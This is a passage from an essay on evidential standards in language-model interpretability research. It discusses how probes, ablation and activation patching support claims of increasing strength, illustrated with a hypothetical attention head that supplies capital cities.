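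They illustrate this with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that causes the masculine form might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to information about the person's sex, which would not. Both readings fit the training data, however many times the result is reproduced there. The two readings predict different results for a sentence in which the doctor is a woman, and only such a sentence can show which is right.

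Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods against the three standards. Concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on expert-labelled concepts, meet the standard of falsifiability, and probes meet that of reproducibility. Sparse autoencoders and attention maps don't fully meet any of the standards, and no family meets all three. The ratings are rough, and it would be better to rate claims than methods. "A probe can read the country from layer 10" is easy to test, while "layer 10 knows about geography" is hard to test with any method. Reproducibility also means little without a null baseline.

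*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that internal evidence often can't choose between hypotheses about a model's mental states, if it has any. The paper uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and *accepting* it, which means treating it as good enough to act on, even without believing it. A builder might accept that a beam is unsafe because a mistake would be serious, while believing that it is probably fine. A probe that detects which statements a model treats as true could be picking up either state. Philosophers tell the two apart by behaviour, because acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts.

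Friedman and Duede find a parallel in research on weakly electric fish, which locate objects with an electric field. Scientists had mapped in detail how the fish react to signals that cover the whole body. When they watched fish catching prey, they realised that those signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow, local ones. Experiments with local signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that nobody had been looking for.

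This is a strong argument against relying on probes alone, and Friedman and Duede do not reject mechanistic work. But behaviour alone doesn't always show which mechanism a model uses either, since a table of sums and a carrying procedure can give the same answers. The two kinds of evidence work best together. For example, an experimenter could raise the stakes in a prompt, see whether the model's answer changes, and then test whether the supposed belief state changed with it.

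### Would full standards stop exploratory work?

Someone who has just noticed an odd attention head can't begin with all six tests. Nobody yet knows which prompts matter or what baseline would be sensible, and the tests can take a lot of work. Mahale, for example, ran thousands of analyses of a single behaviour. If journals demanded that much for every observation, many useful ones would never be published. Lan and colleagues think that a new field benefits from a free-form start, but that this one now has enough experience to begin setting standards, which they want to be minimal and open to revision.

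A researcher can answer the objection by matching the wording of a claim to the stage of the work. An exploratory paper can report that a head is more active when the model names a capital and suggest that the head may retrieve the capital, without having shown that it does. Lin and Liu exempt papers that describe their findings without causal vocabulary. The DeepMind team encourages curiosity-driven work but sets a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task that would validate what they think they have found.

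Careful wording helps only where people will read it, so a cautious sentence in the limitations section will do little if the title says that a head retrieves capitals. Names are especially hard to take back, because once other researchers write about "the capital head", they may rely on the name without checking the evidence. A neutral label, such as the head's layer and number, is safer until the tests are done.

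### One claim at five stages

Imagine that the researcher who found the head for capitals runs five experiments, and that each one succeeds. The strongest sentence that the results support changes as follows:

| Latest result | Strongest sentence permitted |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the capital from the head's output. | "On these prompts, a classifier can identify the right capital from this head's output." |
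| Ablating the head lowers the logit of the right capital. | "On these prompts, removing this head's usual output makes the model less likely to name the right capital." |
| Patching in the head's output from a prompt about Poland changes "Paris" to "Warsaw". | "On these prompts, this head's output carries information that can switch the answer from one capital to another." |
| Patching works on held-out prompts and far exceeds a null baseline. | "The same is true of countries and wordings that we did not use to find the head, and rarely true of other heads." |
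| A new prediction about the content of the head's output comes true. | "When the model names a capital, this head's output specifies the capital itself and not only the country." |

The probe is weak evidence because each country has only one capital. If the head's output identifies France, the classifier itself can learn to pair France with Paris, even if the head carries no information about Paris.

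For the ablation, the researcher replaces the head's output with its average over prompts about many countries, which removes only the information specific to France. The resulting drop shows that this information matters, but the head could still be passing on only the country. If there had been no drop, a backup head might have compensated for the loss.

Patching shows that the head's output is enough to change the answer, at least while the rest of the model works normally. It doesn't show which component looks up the capital, because the head could have passed on "Poland" and later layers could have retrieved "Warsaw".

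The held-out prompts should include countries whose capital is not their best-known city. A head that supplies a country's best-known city would pass every test on France and Poland, but it would push the answer towards "Sydney" when the researcher patches in its output from a prompt about Australia. As a null baseline, the researcher can patch randomly chosen heads in the same way. Repeating the search with the countries and capitals wrongly paired would also help show how strong an effect can arise by chance.

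For the new prediction, the researcher takes the head's output from "The capital of Turkey is" and puts it into "The largest city in Australia is". The possible accounts now imply different answers:

- If the head passes on only the country, the answer should move towards "Istanbul", the largest city in Turkey.
- If it passes on only the request for a capital, the answer should move towards "Canberra".
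- If it supplies the capital itself, the answer should move towards "Ankara".

A head that passed on both the country and the request could also lead to "Ankara", because later layers could combine them. The researcher therefore holds all later heads and feedforward blocks at their original outputs, so that they cannot retrieve the capital. The researcher predicts that the answer will still move towards "Ankara". If it does, the capital must already be in the head's output.

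Even then, "this head retrieves the capital city" is slightly too strong if "retrieves" means that the head finds the capital. Earlier feedforward blocks may have added "Ankara" to the vector at the word "Turkey", and the head may only have copied it from there. To test this, the researcher could check whether the vector at "Turkey" already favours "Ankara" before the head reads it, and whether removing that part of the vector stops the head from supplying the capital. If both are true, "this head copies the capital to the last position" would be better. It would also allow for a second head that does the same.
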